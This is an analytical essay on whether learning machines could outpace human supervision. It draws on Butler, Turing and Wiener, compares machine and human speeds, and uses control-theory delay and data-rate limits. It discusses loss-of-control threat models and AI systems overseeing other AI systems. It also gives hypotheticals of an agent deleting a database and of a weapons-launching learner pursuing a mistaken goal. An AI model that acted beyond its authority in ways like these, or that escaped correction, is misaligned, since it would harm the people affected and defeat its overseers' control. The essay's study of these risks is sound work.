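# Could a fast-learning machine outpace human control?

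## The speed argument and where it came from

Since the 1950s, some scientists have argued that a machine that learns could change faster than people can notice, understand or correct, and that people would then lose control of it. This speed argument is based on two premises, that computers carry out many operations far faster than human brains and that a learning machine changes how it acts as it goes along. Others accept that computers are this fast but reject the conclusion. They hold the handover view, that people lose control only by choosing to delegate, because someone has to give a machine the authority to act without waiting for a human answer and could withhold it.

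The two positions lead to different precautions. If speed alone defeats supervision, a fast enough learning machine is unsafe under any arrangement, and people must either slow it down or not build it. If the problem is instead how people delegate, they can run very fast machines safely as long as they choose well what the machines may do without being asked.

### Learning machines, training runs and agents

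A learning machine changes how it acts based on results, whereas a machine that follows fixed rules treats the same situation the same way every time. In the early 1960s, the mathematician Norbert Wiener gave a definition of learning in *God and Golem, Inc* that still fits. A system that turns incoming messages into outgoing ones learns if its method for doing so keeps changing in a direction that tends to improve its performance by a chosen criterion.

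Wiener's example was a program for playing checkers, the work of A. L. Samuel at IBM. A program of this kind gives every legal move a score. In the simplest case the score is a weighted sum, such as

score = w₁ × (pieces gained) + w₂ × (freedom to move) + w₃ × (squares commanded),

and the program plays the move with the highest score. If the weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ never change, neither does the program's style, and an opponent who finds a trick that works can use it for ever. A learning version goes back over past games, computes which weights would have fitted the won games better than the lost ones, and plays on with those. No programmer types in the new numbers.

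Today's language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, also learn by adjusting weights, though they have far more of them. A model is a network of simple units arranged in layers, and each weight is the strength of one connection between units. Models read and write text in tokens, chunks of about three quarters of an English word. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment to which more than 100 independent experts contributed, describes how developers build such a model in stages. In pre-training, they feed it billions or trillions of examples, and an algorithm adjusts the weights when the model makes mistakes. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In post-training, they refine the model, for example by rewarding good answers and penalising bad ones.

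Each of these stages consists of one or more training runs, bounded periods of adjustment after which the weights usually stay fixed. Developers do update models after release, often by training them further, but people can test a model between training runs. Continual learning, in which a system keeps learning while in use and without a separate training run, would remove those intervals. Wiener's checkers player was somewhere between the two, since it paused its play from time to time to revise its weights.

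An AI agent is a system that carries out a task in many steps with little human input between them. Developers make one by connecting a model to tools such as a web browser, a computer interface and a memory in which it can store notes. The model plans a step, takes it, receives the result and plans the next. A chatbot that only writes text leaves any action to its reader, but an agent's mistakes can take effect before anyone has read its output. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives this as the reason that people find it harder to intervene before an agent's failure does harm. An agent that consults notes on its earlier attempts may also change how it acts within hours, even though the model's weights have not changed.

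### What it means to be in control

A machine's supervisor is the person or institution that watches it and may correct or stop it, such as an engineer reading an agent's log, a company's safety team, or a regulator. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) explains that control in engineering usually means regulating a running system so that it keeps doing what people want despite disturbances. It often works through a feedback loop of monitoring and intervention.

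For the speed argument, the definition of control must include time. Control is the ability to notice a problem, understand it, and change or stop the machine while that still alters the outcome. If an agent deletes a customer database at two in the morning, the engineer who reads the log at nine may understand the error perfectly and be able to switch the agent off in a second, but she had no control over the deletion.

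Writers on AI risk often mean something larger by "loss of control". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses the term for scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and people could regain it only at extreme cost, or never. This would require systems capable of undermining human control, a propensity to use their capabilities that way, and a deployment that gives them the opportunity. The report distinguishes this active loss of control from a passive kind, in which people rely on AI so heavily for decisions that their own control gradually weakens. Defenders of the handover view have something close to the passive kind in mind.

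The speed argument does not fit neatly with either. A machine with no propensity to resist anyone could still make an outcome impossible to correct just by acting quickly, as the agent with the database did. Whether many such small losses would ever add up to the large and lasting one is a separate question, which the early writers on the subject mostly did not address.

### The argument in four premises

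No single author set the argument out in full. Put together from its sources, it runs as follows.

1. Machines work far faster than people.
2. A learning machine changes its own behaviour, at the machine's pace and not at the supervisor's.
3. A supervisor can correct only what he or she can notice, understand and act on in time.
4. Nothing else closes the gap between the two paces.

Therefore people would lose control of a fast learning machine.

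Premise 1 is a matter of measurement, which is complicated because a machine can be fast at each step or merely do many things at once. Premise 2 separates a learning machine from a fast calculator. A supervisor can study a fixed program for a year before running it for a second, and the findings will still apply. A learning machine may have changed since the supervisor studied it last month. Premise 3 nearly restates what control means, but how long noticing, understanding and acting take in real cases is an open question.

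Nothing in these premises requires the machine to be cleverer than people, or hostile to them. A rather stupid machine could satisfy all four.

The argument depends most on premise 4, because the first three premises establish only that a gap exists. To reach the conclusion, one must also rule out every other way of dealing with the gap: making the machine wait for approval, limiting what it can reach, keeping its effects reversible, or setting a second fast machine to watch it. Developers already do the last of these. Casper and Mindermann report that leading AI companies increasingly use AI systems to oversee other AI systems, including in safety testing, and they warn that the human operators may then struggle to understand the oversight. A second machine may therefore close the gap or only move it, and an argument for premise 4 would have to show which.

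Defenders of the handover view mainly dispute this premise. They can accept that machines are fast and learn, and that supervisors are slow, but still hold that the gap does harm only where people have removed the waiting, limits and checks. Supporters of the speed argument will answer that competition or convenience will lead people to remove them. That may well be true, but it is a claim about people, so it moves the speed argument some way towards the handover view.

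### Samuel Butler and the pace of mechanical evolution

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* traces worries about loss of control to Alan Turing, Norbert Wiener and I. J. Good, three founding figures of computing. Good's argument concerned machines that design better machines. Turing and Wiener both mentioned an earlier writer, the English novelist Samuel Butler.

In June 1863, four years after Darwin published *On the Origin of Species*, Butler was living in New Zealand and sent a letter titled *Darwin Among the Machines* to *The Press*, a Christchurch newspaper. He signed it Cellarius. The letter compared the "gigantic strides" of machinery, from the lever to the steamship *Great Eastern*, with the slow progress of animals and plants. Butler wrote that people were creating their own successors and daily giving them more of a "self-regulating, self-acting power" that would do for machines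 what intellect had done for the human race. He thought it was "simply a question of time" before machines held supremacy over the world, and he called for every machine to be destroyed.

Butler returned to the theme in his satirical novel *Erewhon* (1872), and recalled in a later preface that the letter was the first part of the novel he wrote. Three chapters are presented as a treatise by an unnamed scholar of an imaginary country. In the first, *The Book of the Machines*, the scholar says he fears the "extraordinary rapidity" with which machines "are becoming something very different", but not any machine that already exists. He compares their advances over the last thousand years with perhaps twenty million years of conscious life, and asks whether people should not watch the movement jealously and check it "while we can still check it".

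That last phrase already contains the idea that machines can be corrected only for a limited time. But the speed involved is different from the speed in premise 1. Butler was writing about how fast designs improve from one generation of machines to the next, and the fear his scholar states here does not depend on how fast any machine works. Premise 2 is also missing, because Butler's machines do not learn. People improve them, and so people set the pace that alarmed him. In the letter, Butler gave usefulness to people the role among machines that natural selection has among animals.

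Butler did touch on premise 4. The scholar in his novel gives no more than a sentence each to two things that might make up the difference. He thinks nobody can count on a matching advance in human powers, and that it will never be safe to trust people's moral influence over machines. Otherwise Butler extrapolated, arguing that because machines have advanced quickly, they will go on advancing until they rule. In the letter, his only support for the final step was the remark that no one of a truly philosophic mind could doubt it.

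The letter also contains much of the opposing view, that people will hand control to machines without being forced to. Butler wrote that every day more people were devoting their lives to tending machines. If anyone objected that destroying all the machines had become impossible, he argued, this would prove that the servitude had already begun and that people were "absolutely acquiescent" in it. He expected machines to treat people kindly, much as people treat horses and dogs, because machines depend on people to reproduce. Readers have good reason not to take all this at face value, but the speed argument and the handover view both begin in this newspaper letter.

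### Turing's schoolmaster and his prediction

Turing, the British mathematician who had laid the foundations of computer science in the 1930s, brought in the idea of a machine that learns from experience, which Butler lacked. He described it in *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (Turing, 1951), a talk for *The '51 Society*, a discussion programme that the BBC made in Manchester. The talk questioned the common belief that nobody can make a machine to think for them.

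Turing's proposed machine would keep an indexed record of what it had done. When it had a choice to make, it would look up what it had chosen in similar situations and whether the outcome was good or bad, and choose accordingly. A schoolmaster who knew nothing in detail about its inner workings would teach it by pressing two keys, one for pleasure and the other for pain. A mechanic would keep the machine in order, and if he suspected a fault he could return it to an earlier state and ask the schoolmaster to repeat the lessons from there.

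Compared with the machines people later worried about, Turing's learner is well supervised. It learns only as fast as it is given lessons. The schoolmaster can reward and punish it, and a second person can undo what it has learned. The schoolmaster is handicapped by not knowing how the machine works, but Turing's reason for this had nothing to do with safety. He wanted to rule out the suspicion that the mechanic had built in the right answers.

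Turing ended with a prediction, which *Irony with a Point* (Gonçalves, 2023) quotes in full. He said that once machine thinking had begun, it would probably "not take long to outstrip our feeble powers". Machines would not die, and they could sharpen one another's wits by talking. He therefore concluded that sooner or later "we should have to expect the machines to take control", much as Butler had described in *Erewhon*.

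Turing offered very little argument here. His two reasons, long life and conversation, explain how machines might accumulate ability, but neither concerns operating speed. He gave no reason for the claim that it would "not take long". He also gave no support for the step from outstripping people to taking control, beyond the word "therefore" and a reference to a satirical novel. He no longer mentioned the schoolmaster and the mechanic, and he did not explain why the two keys would stop working or why nobody would return the machine to an earlier state. He came close to premise 3 when he joked that intellectuals who feared for their jobs would have plenty to do in trying to understand what the machines were saying.

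In another radio talk, first broadcast on 15 May 1951, Turing did consider a means of control. He said people might keep machines subservient "by turning off the power at strategic moments", but even then they would feel greatly humbled as a species. He expected this danger, if it came at all, within the next thousand years, and called it remote but not astronomically remote.

Readers disagree about how seriously Turing meant these predictions. *Alan Turing and evil Artificial Intelligence* (2018), an article on Oxford University Press's blog, presents them as mockery of the newspaper panic over "electronic brains", and takes the mention of *Erewhon* as the sign that Turing was being ironic. The article weakens its case by conflating the two talks. In the passages that Gonçalves reproduces, Turing mentioned *Erewhon* in one talk and turning off the power in the other, where he went on to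 say that the danger was "certainly something which can give us anxiety". Gonçalves also thinks Turing was being ironic, but with a serious purpose. On this reading, Turing was needling intellectuals who guarded their own standing, and he believed that the machines he described were possible.

Gonçalves has the stronger case, but the speed argument depends little on who is right, because a sincere prediction without reasons would support premise 4 no more than a joke would.

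### Wiener's two time scales

The reasons came from Wiener, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things. In December 1959 he lectured to a meeting of the American Association for the Advancement of Science in Chicago, and the following May the journal *Science* printed a version as *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960). In it, he disputed a belief he attributed to the man in the street, that only what people have put into a machine can come out of it, and that man-made machines must therefore always remain open to human interference. He complained that people who believed this had dismissed Butler's warnings too easily.

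In his reply, Wiener conceded that people perhaps cannot, even in principle, build a machine whose behaviour they would never come to understand. But understanding it might take years or generations, longer than the machine needs to do its work. Machines already act much faster and more precisely than people over a limited range of operations, so they can outdo people at a task without being more intelligent. Wiener therefore wrote that human criticism of machines, though possible in theory, "may be ineffective until long after it is relevant". He compared this to driving a car, which may have hit something head on by the time the driver has seen the danger and braked.

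This argument gives the reasoning behind premise 3 and connects premise 1 to the loss of control without assuming that machines are more intelligent than people. Wiener thought the brain was a much better control apparatus in the higher areas of logic, and he expected it to stay ahead at some level for a long time.

His evidence for premise 2 was the checkers program. He reported that after 10 to 20 hours of play and training, such machines could become markedly better at the game than the person who had programmed them, and so they "most definitely escape from the completely effective control" of their maker. The words "completely effective" greatly limit this claim. The programmer could no longer foresee the moves or count on winning, but he could still stop the game whenever he liked, and nothing outside the game depended on the result. So the example shows a machine learning to play in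 ways its maker didn't understand, in a setting where this did him no harm.

Near the end of the article, Wiener gave the general cause of the problem, which is that "man and machine operate on two distinct time scales" that do not mesh without serious trouble. He thought the trouble would arise between any two controllers of very different speeds, whichever was faster. His second example was science, where the human is the faster of the two. He wrote that fifty years in the development of science are like a day in one person's life, so a single scientist sees too little of the process to judge where it is going.

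People who cite the article for the speed argument can easily miss its condition about purpose. Wiener wrote that if we use a machine whose action is so fast and irrevocable that we cannot step in before it has finished, we had better be quite sure that the purpose we put into it is the one we really want. He imagined a learning machine in charge of launching nuclear weapons. It would have to train on war games because there would be no real wars to learn from. If the rules for winning the game did not match what the country wanted, the machine might win on points at the cost of national survival. The disaster in this example has two causes, a wrong purpose and the lack of time to correct it, and the same speed would do no harm if the purpose were right.

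Wiener thus left premise 4 undefended and to some extent argued against it. To deal with the gap, he proposed that human understanding of machines should develop in step with their performance, and that people should settle the purpose correctly before they start the machine. He did not explain how to do either. He gave no figures for the speed of machines or supervisors, and he did not ask whether people might build the machine to wait. Nearly all his claims about control contain the word "may". He did establish that people who can in principle understand and stop a machine may not be able to do so in time.

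## How much faster machines think than people

The usual evidence for premise 1, that machines work far faster than people, is a comparison of neurons with processors. A neuron, the brain's signalling cell, fires at most a few hundred times a second, and most fire far less often. A modern processor's clock, the regular signal that keeps its circuits in step, ticks about a billion times a second. That is ten million times the rate of a neuron firing a hundred times a second.

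The philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote on the website Edge in 2009 that an artificial neuron can operate a million times faster than a biological one. His book *Superintelligence* (2014) put the figure for components at ten million, according to the reading guide *Superintelligence 5*. Both figures are for individual components, and most of the speed advantage disappears when those components work on a sentence or a plan.

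### Minds to which people stand still

Bostrom calls a machine with this advantage a speed superintelligence, which the reference entry *Speed superintelligence* defines as a system with the abilities of an ordinary human mind but a far higher speed. His simplest example is a whole brain emulation, a computer simulation of a brain detailed enough to think as the brain does. The blog post *On the potential of superfast minds* (2024) reproduces his description of an emulation running at ten thousand times human speed. It would read a book in a few seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. If a friend dropped a teacup, Bostrom wrote, the emulation could watch it fall for several hours, though a half-second fall would actually seem to last about an hour and a half. At a million times human speed, the emulation would do a thousand years of intellectual work in one working day.

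Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, reversed the roles in *That Alien Message*, a story in which humanity is fast and the beings outside its world are slow. Critch's *Slow motion videos as AI risk intuition pumps* describes a demonstration for people who doubt that AI is dangerous. He shows them a slow-motion film of people at a station as a train stops, then asks them to imagine AI systems all over the world deciding and acting ten million times faster than people. One calendar year would be like ten million years for these systems, and people would seem as stationary as plants. Critch had tried the argument on about 30 people and shown half of them the film. He thought those who saw it spent longer working out for themselves how things could go wrong, but he offered this as an impression from conversations, not as an experimental result.

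One reader of Critch's post calculated from the frame rates that the film probably slows events about 26 times. If so, a factor of 26 is enough to make a crowd look almost like a photograph, and people would seem very slow even to a machine much less than ten million times faster than they are. But Bostrom's and Critch's examples both assume the size of the speed difference. They illustrate what it would mean, but they aren't evidence that any machine thinks that much faster than people.

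### Why a clock tick is not a step of thought

*Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* (Erdil, 2024) describes the steps between a tick of a processor's clock and a word of a language model's output. Its example is Nvidia's A100, a graphics processing unit (GPU). GPUs are chips that do very many multiplications at once, and most language models run on them. The A100's clock ticks up to 1.41 billion times a second, but the chip gets very little done in one tick. Fetching a number from the closest memory on the chip takes about 30 ticks, and fetching one from the next closest takes 200 to 350.

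A language model's basic operation is matrix multiplication, in which one layer of the network applies its weights to the numbers from the layer before. Because of delays in memory and in starting each job, an A100 needs at least 4.5 microseconds, or over 6,000 clock ticks, for any matrix multiplication. Keeping most of the chip busy makes the service affordable, but it requires large multiplications that each last around 100 microseconds.

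Next come the layers. Erdil assumed a typical large model with about 100 of them, each needing at least two multiplications in a row. No layer can start until the previous one has finished, so the times add up:

100 layers × 2 multiplications × 100 microseconds = 20 milliseconds for each token.

The model must produce each token before it can compute the next, so it adds at most 50 tokens a second to a single piece of text. Each token therefore takes at least 20 milliseconds, or about 28 million clock cycles, which more than uses up the ten-million-fold speed advantage.

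Fifty tokens a second is about 37 words a second, at three quarters of a word per token. An average adult reads about four words a second, so Erdil somewhat understated the gap when he called the machine's rate "not too far from human reading speed". In the discussion under the post, he estimated that a model is roughly 20 times faster than a person typing quickly, whereas computers multiply whole numbers at least ten billion times faster than people do. He argued that anyone who concludes from the first figure that a language model thinks faster than a person should also conclude from the second that a pocket calculator thinks faster than a language model.

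He then made the stronger claim that machine learning models did not think faster than people in any meaningful sense. He based this on an estimate that the brain does the equivalent of 10¹⁵ arithmetic operations a second. A model needed between 10¹¹ and 10¹² operations per token, so a computer with the brain's capacity could run one at 1,000 to 10,000 tokens a second. This step is weaker than the others. One commenter objected that such estimates describe what goes on inside a brain, whereas a chip's rating describes what a user can get out of it. No person can write 1,000 words a second, whatever the capacity of their neurons, and output speed is what matters for control.

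### What purpose-built hardware has changed

Erdil's figure of 50 assumed a general-purpose chip run in the most economical way. A commenter who worked on AI chips replied that engineers could give every weight in a model its own multiplying circuit. A model with 175 billion weights would then need about 310,000 times the silicon area of an H100, the GPU that followed the A100, but it could run on the order of a million times faster than a brain. Another participant objected that the speed of light would limit such a design. He estimated that a single circuit with 10¹⁵ multipliers would cover about two square kilometres, and that a signal would take over three microseconds to cross one kilometre, limiting the clock to about 300,000 ticks a second. The engineer proposed dividing the layers among thousands of chips joined by optical links so each chip could keep its fast clock, though messages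 between chips would still take time. He also conceded that probably nobody would build such a machine, because slower ones that share their hardware among many users earn more money.

In *LLMs can be faster*, Gwern (2025) made a more modest argument based on specialized chips that already existed. He argued that no law of nature limits thought to human speed, and that an AI system no smarter than a person could still think much faster.

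Companies have since made some progress in this direction. Cerebras, a Californian firm, makes a chip the size of a dinner plate with 44 gigabytes of on-chip memory, so a model's weights do not have to travel far. OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (August 2026) announced a service that runs GPT-5.6 Sol, then the company's most capable model, on this hardware at up to 750 tokens a second, 15 times Erdil's figure. OpenAI described the service as up to 14 times faster than its standard one, which would run at about 54 tokens a second.

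In a second case, VentureBeat (2026) reported in May that the testing firm Artificial Analysis had measured Cerebras running Kimi K2.6, a Chinese model with a trillion weights, at 981 tokens a second. This was 23 times the median for companies offering the model, so the median was about 43 tokens a second. More than two years later, Erdil's arithmetic therefore still describes ordinary services quite well, and fails only for those who pay for special hardware.

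The highest reported speeds come from small models. Willison (2026), a programmer who tracks such claims on his blog, noted in February that the Canadian company Taalas had built Llama 3.1 8B into a chip and reached 17,000 tokens a second. The model dated from July 2024 and had only eight billion weights, which the company stored at reduced precision to save space. Taalas cannot load a newer, better model onto the same chip. Google's DiffusionGemma generates many tokens at once and refines them over several rounds, so it does not have to wait for each previous token. Willison got more than 500 tokens a second from it in June.

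Faster models tend to be more expensive or produce worse output. In February 2026 Anthropic offered a version of its model Claude Opus 4.6 that was 2.5 times faster at six times the usual price. The same month Willison asked two of OpenAI's coding models, one of them a smaller version built for speed, to draw a pelican on a bicycle. The slower model's pelican was "a lot better". GPT-5.6 Sol at 750 tokens a second matters for premise 1 because a company sped up its best model without having to substitute a weaker one.

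### Three ways of being fast

Tokens per second in a single answer measures serial speed, which is how quickly a system completes steps that must follow one another. Throughput is the total work it does per second, including work done in parallel. The two can differ enormously in the same machine. When Cerebras runs Kimi K2.6, each layer of the model can work on a different customer's request. James Wang, the company's director of product marketing, compared the requests to people queuing for bagels. Adding requests to the queue raises throughput but doesn't make any individual answer arrive sooner.

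*Superintelligence 5* compares one person who thinks and works at ten times normal speed with ten people at normal speed. The fast person would find a fact on the internet in a tenth of the usual time, while the ten people searching in parallel would find it only a little sooner than one of them would alone. The ten would do just as well as the fast person on work that divides neatly, such as checking 10,000 invoices.

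A system that has to reason at length can be quick at each step but slow to finish the whole task. VentureBeat gives the example of a coding request with 10,000 tokens of input and a 500-token answer. Cerebras completed it in 5.6 seconds, compared with 163.7 seconds on the model developer's own service. At 981 tokens a second, writing the answer takes only half a second. The other five seconds went on processing the request and on the reasoning the model does before it answers.

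A machine can even be slower than a person. Erdil's example was chess in 1997, when programs on home computers could match the best human players only if they had orders of magnitude more time to think. Those computers did arithmetic far faster than any grandmaster, but they had to examine so many more positions that they lost the advantage. Other participants in the discussion proposed comparing speeds only on the harder tasks that both people and machines can do. One of them used this rule to put the language models of early 2024 at 10 to 100 times human speed. The rule is sensible, but it means that no single number supports premise 1, which has to be checked for each kind of work.

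### How fast people are

The best-known estimate for humans comes from Zheng and Meister (2024), neuroscientists at the California Institute of Technology, who concluded in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* that human behaviour carries about 10 bits of information a second. A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely, so 10 bits a second is like picking one of about a thousand equally likely possibilities every second.

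Their calculation for typing shows how the measure works. An advanced typist copies 120 words a minute, or two a second, and they took a word to be five characters. English is so predictable that each further character carries only about one bit, because a reader could often have guessed it. This gives

2 words a second × 5 characters × 1 bit = 10 bits a second.

The force of each keystroke does not count, because it doesn't change the text. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026), a paper on connecting brains to computers, describes the quantity as how much uncertainty about a task's outcome a person can remove per second.

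People seem to process information slowly even when they barely move. Zheng and Meister looked at competitors who study a Rubik's cube and then solve it blindfolded. A record holder memorised one of the cube's roughly 2⁶⁵ arrangements in about 5.5 seconds, which works out to 12 bits a second. Memorising binary digits came out at 5 bits a second, playing the computer game StarCraft professionally at 10, and reading English at 28 to 45. The light-sensitive cells of one eye can send over a billion bits a second, but the brain discards nearly all of that information.

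The main objection to the figure is that it leaves out unconscious signals. Britton Sauerbrei, a neuroscientist at Case Western Reserve University, told The New York Times (2024) that counting the signals people use to stand, walk or recover from a trip would give "a vastly higher bit rate". He and a colleague, Pruszynski, developed this objection in a published comment. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) reports their view that unconscious control of movement occupies most of the neurons in the nervous system and carries most of a person's information. But Sauerbrei also told the newspaper that he found the argument "pretty airtight" for conscious tasks. Reading a log and deciding whether to stop a machine is a conscious task, so his objection doesn't affect the part of the estimate that matters for supervision.

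The result also depends on how predictable the analyst takes language to be. An earlier study of 17 languages put speech at 39 bits a second. *From "um" to "yeah"* (2024), an analysis of recorded English conversations, put it at only 13, because it used a language model to allow for how much a listener can guess from what came before. The estimate of ten bits a second is therefore accurate to within a factor of three or four.

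That is precise enough for a comparison with machines. Applying Zheng and Meister's calculation for the typist to a model that writes 750 tokens a second, or about 560 words, gives 2,800 bits a second, which is 280 times the typist's rate. The model's prose may be more predictable than ordinary English, which would lower the figure, but neither this nor the uncertainty about people could bring the ratio anywhere near ten million.

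### An hour of output

Reading speed gives a more direct comparison, because people often have to read what a language model wrote to know what it has done. In *How many words do we read per minute?*, Brysbaert (2019) combined 190 studies with 18,573 participants and found that adults silently read English non-fiction at an average of 238 words a minute and fiction at 260.

Suppose a model writes 750 tokens a second without pausing. In an hour it produces 750 × 3,600 = 2.7 million tokens, or about 2 million words. A person reading 238 words a minute would need about 8,500 minutes to read them, or about 140 hours, which is three and a half working weeks. The same calculation for the other speeds follows.

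| System | Tokens a second | Hours needed to read one hour's output |
|---|---|---|
| A100, Erdil's estimate (2024) | 50 | 9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Ultrafast (2026) | 750 | 140 |
| Kimi K2.6 on Cerebras (2026) | 981 | 185 |
| Llama 3.1 8B on Taalas (2026) | 17,000 | 3,200 |

The ratio for one of the best models of 2026 is near 140, and even the small model on its special chip falls short of ten million by a factor of about 3,000. These figures could be too low or too high. Brysbaert's readers were reading for ordinary comprehension, and someone checking a program for mistakes will read more slowly. But much of what a model writes interests nobody, and a person may be able to judge the result without reading how the model got there.

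These ratios are for one copy of one model, but companies run many copies at once, which multiplies them. A hundred copies at 750 tokens a second would produce in an hour what one person needs 14,000 hours to read. About 70,000 copies would raise the ratio to ten million, the same as in the clock comparison. Numbers of that order are plausible. Willison quotes the software company Cursor as saying that it ran "hundreds of thousands" of simulated coding environments at the same time to train a single model. Outpacing human readers doesn't require special hardware either, since one copy at the standard 54 tokens a second already produces as much text as ten people can read in the same time.

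However, a ratio of ten million reached this way measures throughput, and it has different consequences from the ratio Critch asked people to imagine. Seventy thousand copies working on separate problems have not had ten million years to think about any one of them. People can also divide up the reading, at least in principle, because one person can read the second copy's output without knowing anything about the first's. Extra readers help much less with one long chain of steps, because anyone who starts in the middle has to find out what came before. The part of the gap that comes from serial speed is therefore harder to close by adding people, though it is the smaller part.

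### Where speed gains little

Most tasks also include steps that a faster model does not shorten. A job might take a person nine hours of reading and writing, plus one hour of waiting for other people's replies. A machine 140 times faster would do the reading and writing in about four minutes but still wait the full hour, so it would finish the whole job a little over nine times as fast. Computer engineers call this limit Amdahl's law. Because the hour of waiting stays the same, no machine could do this job more than ten times as fast as the person.

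OpenAI's account of its own researchers fits this pattern. They used to start a batch of experiments in the evening and look at the results in the morning. With the faster service, they could run and review several batches in a working day. That gain is large, but smaller than the 14-fold increase in the model's speed. It shrinks further when an experiment has to wait for a metal casting to cool or cells to grow.

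Movement has a similar limit. In the discussion of Critch's film, one commenter pointed out that the energy needed for a movement rises with the square of its speed, so a drone that flew a hundred times faster would need ten thousand times the energy. A fast AI system in charge of an existing military drone could not make it fly that fast, but it could remove the pause in which the drone waits for a human operator to confirm a target.

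Another commenter found this more worrying than reassuring, because people who delegate such decisions to a machine will have an advantage over those who don't.

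## Why a slow supervisor can lose control of a fast process

Premise 3 is about whether the supervisor can act in time, and how much time there is depends on what the machine's mistakes do before the supervisor responds. A person who reads a hundred times more slowly than a model writes can therefore still control it.

Wiener treated this as a problem of feedback. In his 1960 article, he wrote that we may fail to avert a disaster even if we can change the machine's course, because we may lack the information we need to decide how to act. He compared this to locomotor ataxia, in which a patient's muscles and motor nerves may be sound, but he can't stand up because he can't reliably sense his position or whether he is about to fall. If a machine works through its data faster than people can, "we may not know, until too late, when to turn it off".

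Wiener also imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity. Its owner might go bankrupt from a huge stock of unsaleable bottles before he learned that he should have stopped production six months earlier. Making bottles is not especially fast, but they keep piling up during the half year he takes to learn of the mistake. So whether a supervisor is too slow depends on how quickly the harm builds up, which may have little to do with how fast the machine computes.

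### How long a delay a supervisor can afford

Control theory, the mathematics of feedback, has an exact answer for the simplest case. Suppose a system is off course by an amount y, the error. Left alone, the error grows in proportion to its own size, at a rate a. The supervisor pushes back in proportion to the error with a strength k, but responds to the error as it was a time T ago. T is the feedback delay, the time between the machine's going wrong and the moment the correction takes effect. Then

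change in y per unit of time = a × (y now) − k × (y a time T ago).

With no delay, any k greater than a will make the error shrink. Kunisch and Rodrigues (2025), in *Stabilization of nonautonomous linear parabolic equations with inputs subject to time-delay*, proved that with a delay of 1/a or more, no value of k works. The supervisor can steady the system only if

a × T < 1.

A rough calculation shows where the 1 comes from. If the error is changing slowly, its value a time T ago was about y − T × (change in y per unit of time). Substituting this into the equation and rearranging gives

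(1 − kT) × (change in y per unit of time) = −(k − a) × y.

If k is greater than a and kT is less than 1, the error shrinks. If kT is greater than 1, the bracket on the left turns negative and the error grows. The supervisor therefore needs a k above a but not much above 1/T, which is possible only if a is below 1/T.

An error that grows at rate a doubles in about 0.69/a, so the delay must be shorter than about 1.44 doubling times. If an error doubles every hour, the limit is 87 minutes. If the supervisor responds in 30 minutes, the error grows by 41% before the first correction takes effect, and a well-chosen correction then brings it back to zero. If the supervisor responds in two days, no correction of this kind will work. The error would double 48 times before the first correction, which multiplies it by about 280 trillion. A real error would stop growing long before that, when it used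 up the money, computers or other resources its growth depends on, so the correction would arrive after the process had already done all the damage it could.

Correcting an error more strongly does not make up for correcting it late. The formula that Kunisch and Rodrigues used gives the longest tolerable delay for each strength of correction. The results below are for an error that doubles every hour.

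| Strength of push, as a multiple of the error's growth rate | Longest tolerable delay |
|---|---|
| Barely above 1 | 87 minutes |
| 2 | 52 minutes |
| 4 | 29 minutes |
| 10 | 13 minutes |

The supervisor with a 30-minute delay succeeds when it pushes back at twice the growth rate but fails at four times the growth rate. Because of the delay, the stronger push continues after the original error is gone and drives the system past zero, creating an error in the opposite direction. The next push overshoots in the same way, and the swings get larger.

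The same limit applies to balancing a stick on a fingertip. *Stability, Delays and Multiple Characteristic Roots in Dynamical Systems* (2021) gives the longest tolerable delay for an upright pendulum as √(2l/g), where l is the length and g is the acceleration due to gravity, assuming the controller responds to both the angle and how fast it is changing. The limit is about 0.45 seconds for a pendulum one metre long and 0.17 seconds for one of 15 centimetres. People can therefore learn to balance a broom but not a pencil, although they use the same eyes and hands for both.

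Applying this equation to AI is only an analogy. The equation is linear, so doubling the error doubles everything else in it, and it describes one error with a fixed growth rate. An AI agent's mistakes might stall, jump or spread in several directions at once, and there is no agreed way to measure how fast they grow. Supervisors also have options other than a correction in proportion to the error. They may have an off switch, and if it works reliably, even someone who takes two days to use it will stop the process. The delay then determines how much harm happens first. The number 1.44 also doesn't hold for every kind of system. Kunisch and Rodrigues point out that in some systems described by wave-like equations, an arbitrarily small delay can ruin a correction that would otherwise work. We can reasonably carry over the comparison between the supervisor's delay and the time the trouble takes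 to double, but not the exact threshold.

### How much a supervisor needs to know

The patient with ataxia has a different problem, since his trouble is missing information. Control theory has a result about this too, the data-rate theorem. According to *Minimum data rate for stabilization of linear systems with parametric uncertainties* (2014), there is a critical rate of information for steadying a system over a communication channel, and it depends only on the parts of the system that are unstable. *Invariance Properties of Controlled Stochastic Nonlinear Systems under Information Constraints* (2019) gives the rate for linear systems without noise as a sum of logarithms. In bits, it is

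log₂(g₁) + log₂(g₂) + …,

where each g is the factor by which one independent error multiplies per unit of time. Errors that shrink by themselves do not count.

If a single error doubles every hour, the supervisor needs log₂(2) = 1 bit of information an hour. Suppose she knows only that the error lies within some range. An hour later, the range is twice as wide. The answer to one yes-or-no question, whether the error is in the upper half, brings the range back to its former width. If she gets less information than this, her uncertainty keeps growing and she cannot tell what correction to make.

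Controlling an error that doubles every hour takes only about one bit of information an hour. Zheng and Meister estimate that human behaviour runs at 10 bits a second, or 36,000 bits an hour, which in principle is enough for 36,000 such errors. On this measure people have plenty of capacity, and delay is a much more serious weakness. But the theorem counts only information about the errors. If a model writes two million words an hour, the one fact that matters may be somewhere among them, and a supervisor who reads for a week might still miss it.

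### Errors that fade, and corrections made in advance

Both results apply to errors that grow. *Lower bounds on the maximum delay margin by analytic interpolation* (2018) observes that a process that is already stable tolerates any delay, because a controller that does nothing keeps it stable. This is true however fast the process runs. For example, the chip that decodes video in a phone works too fast for anyone to watch, and it occasionally gets a patch of the picture wrong. Nobody needs to supervise it, because a later frame soon replaces the patch. The speed argument therefore needs an assumption missing from its four premises, that the machine's mistakes persist or grow if nobody corrects them.

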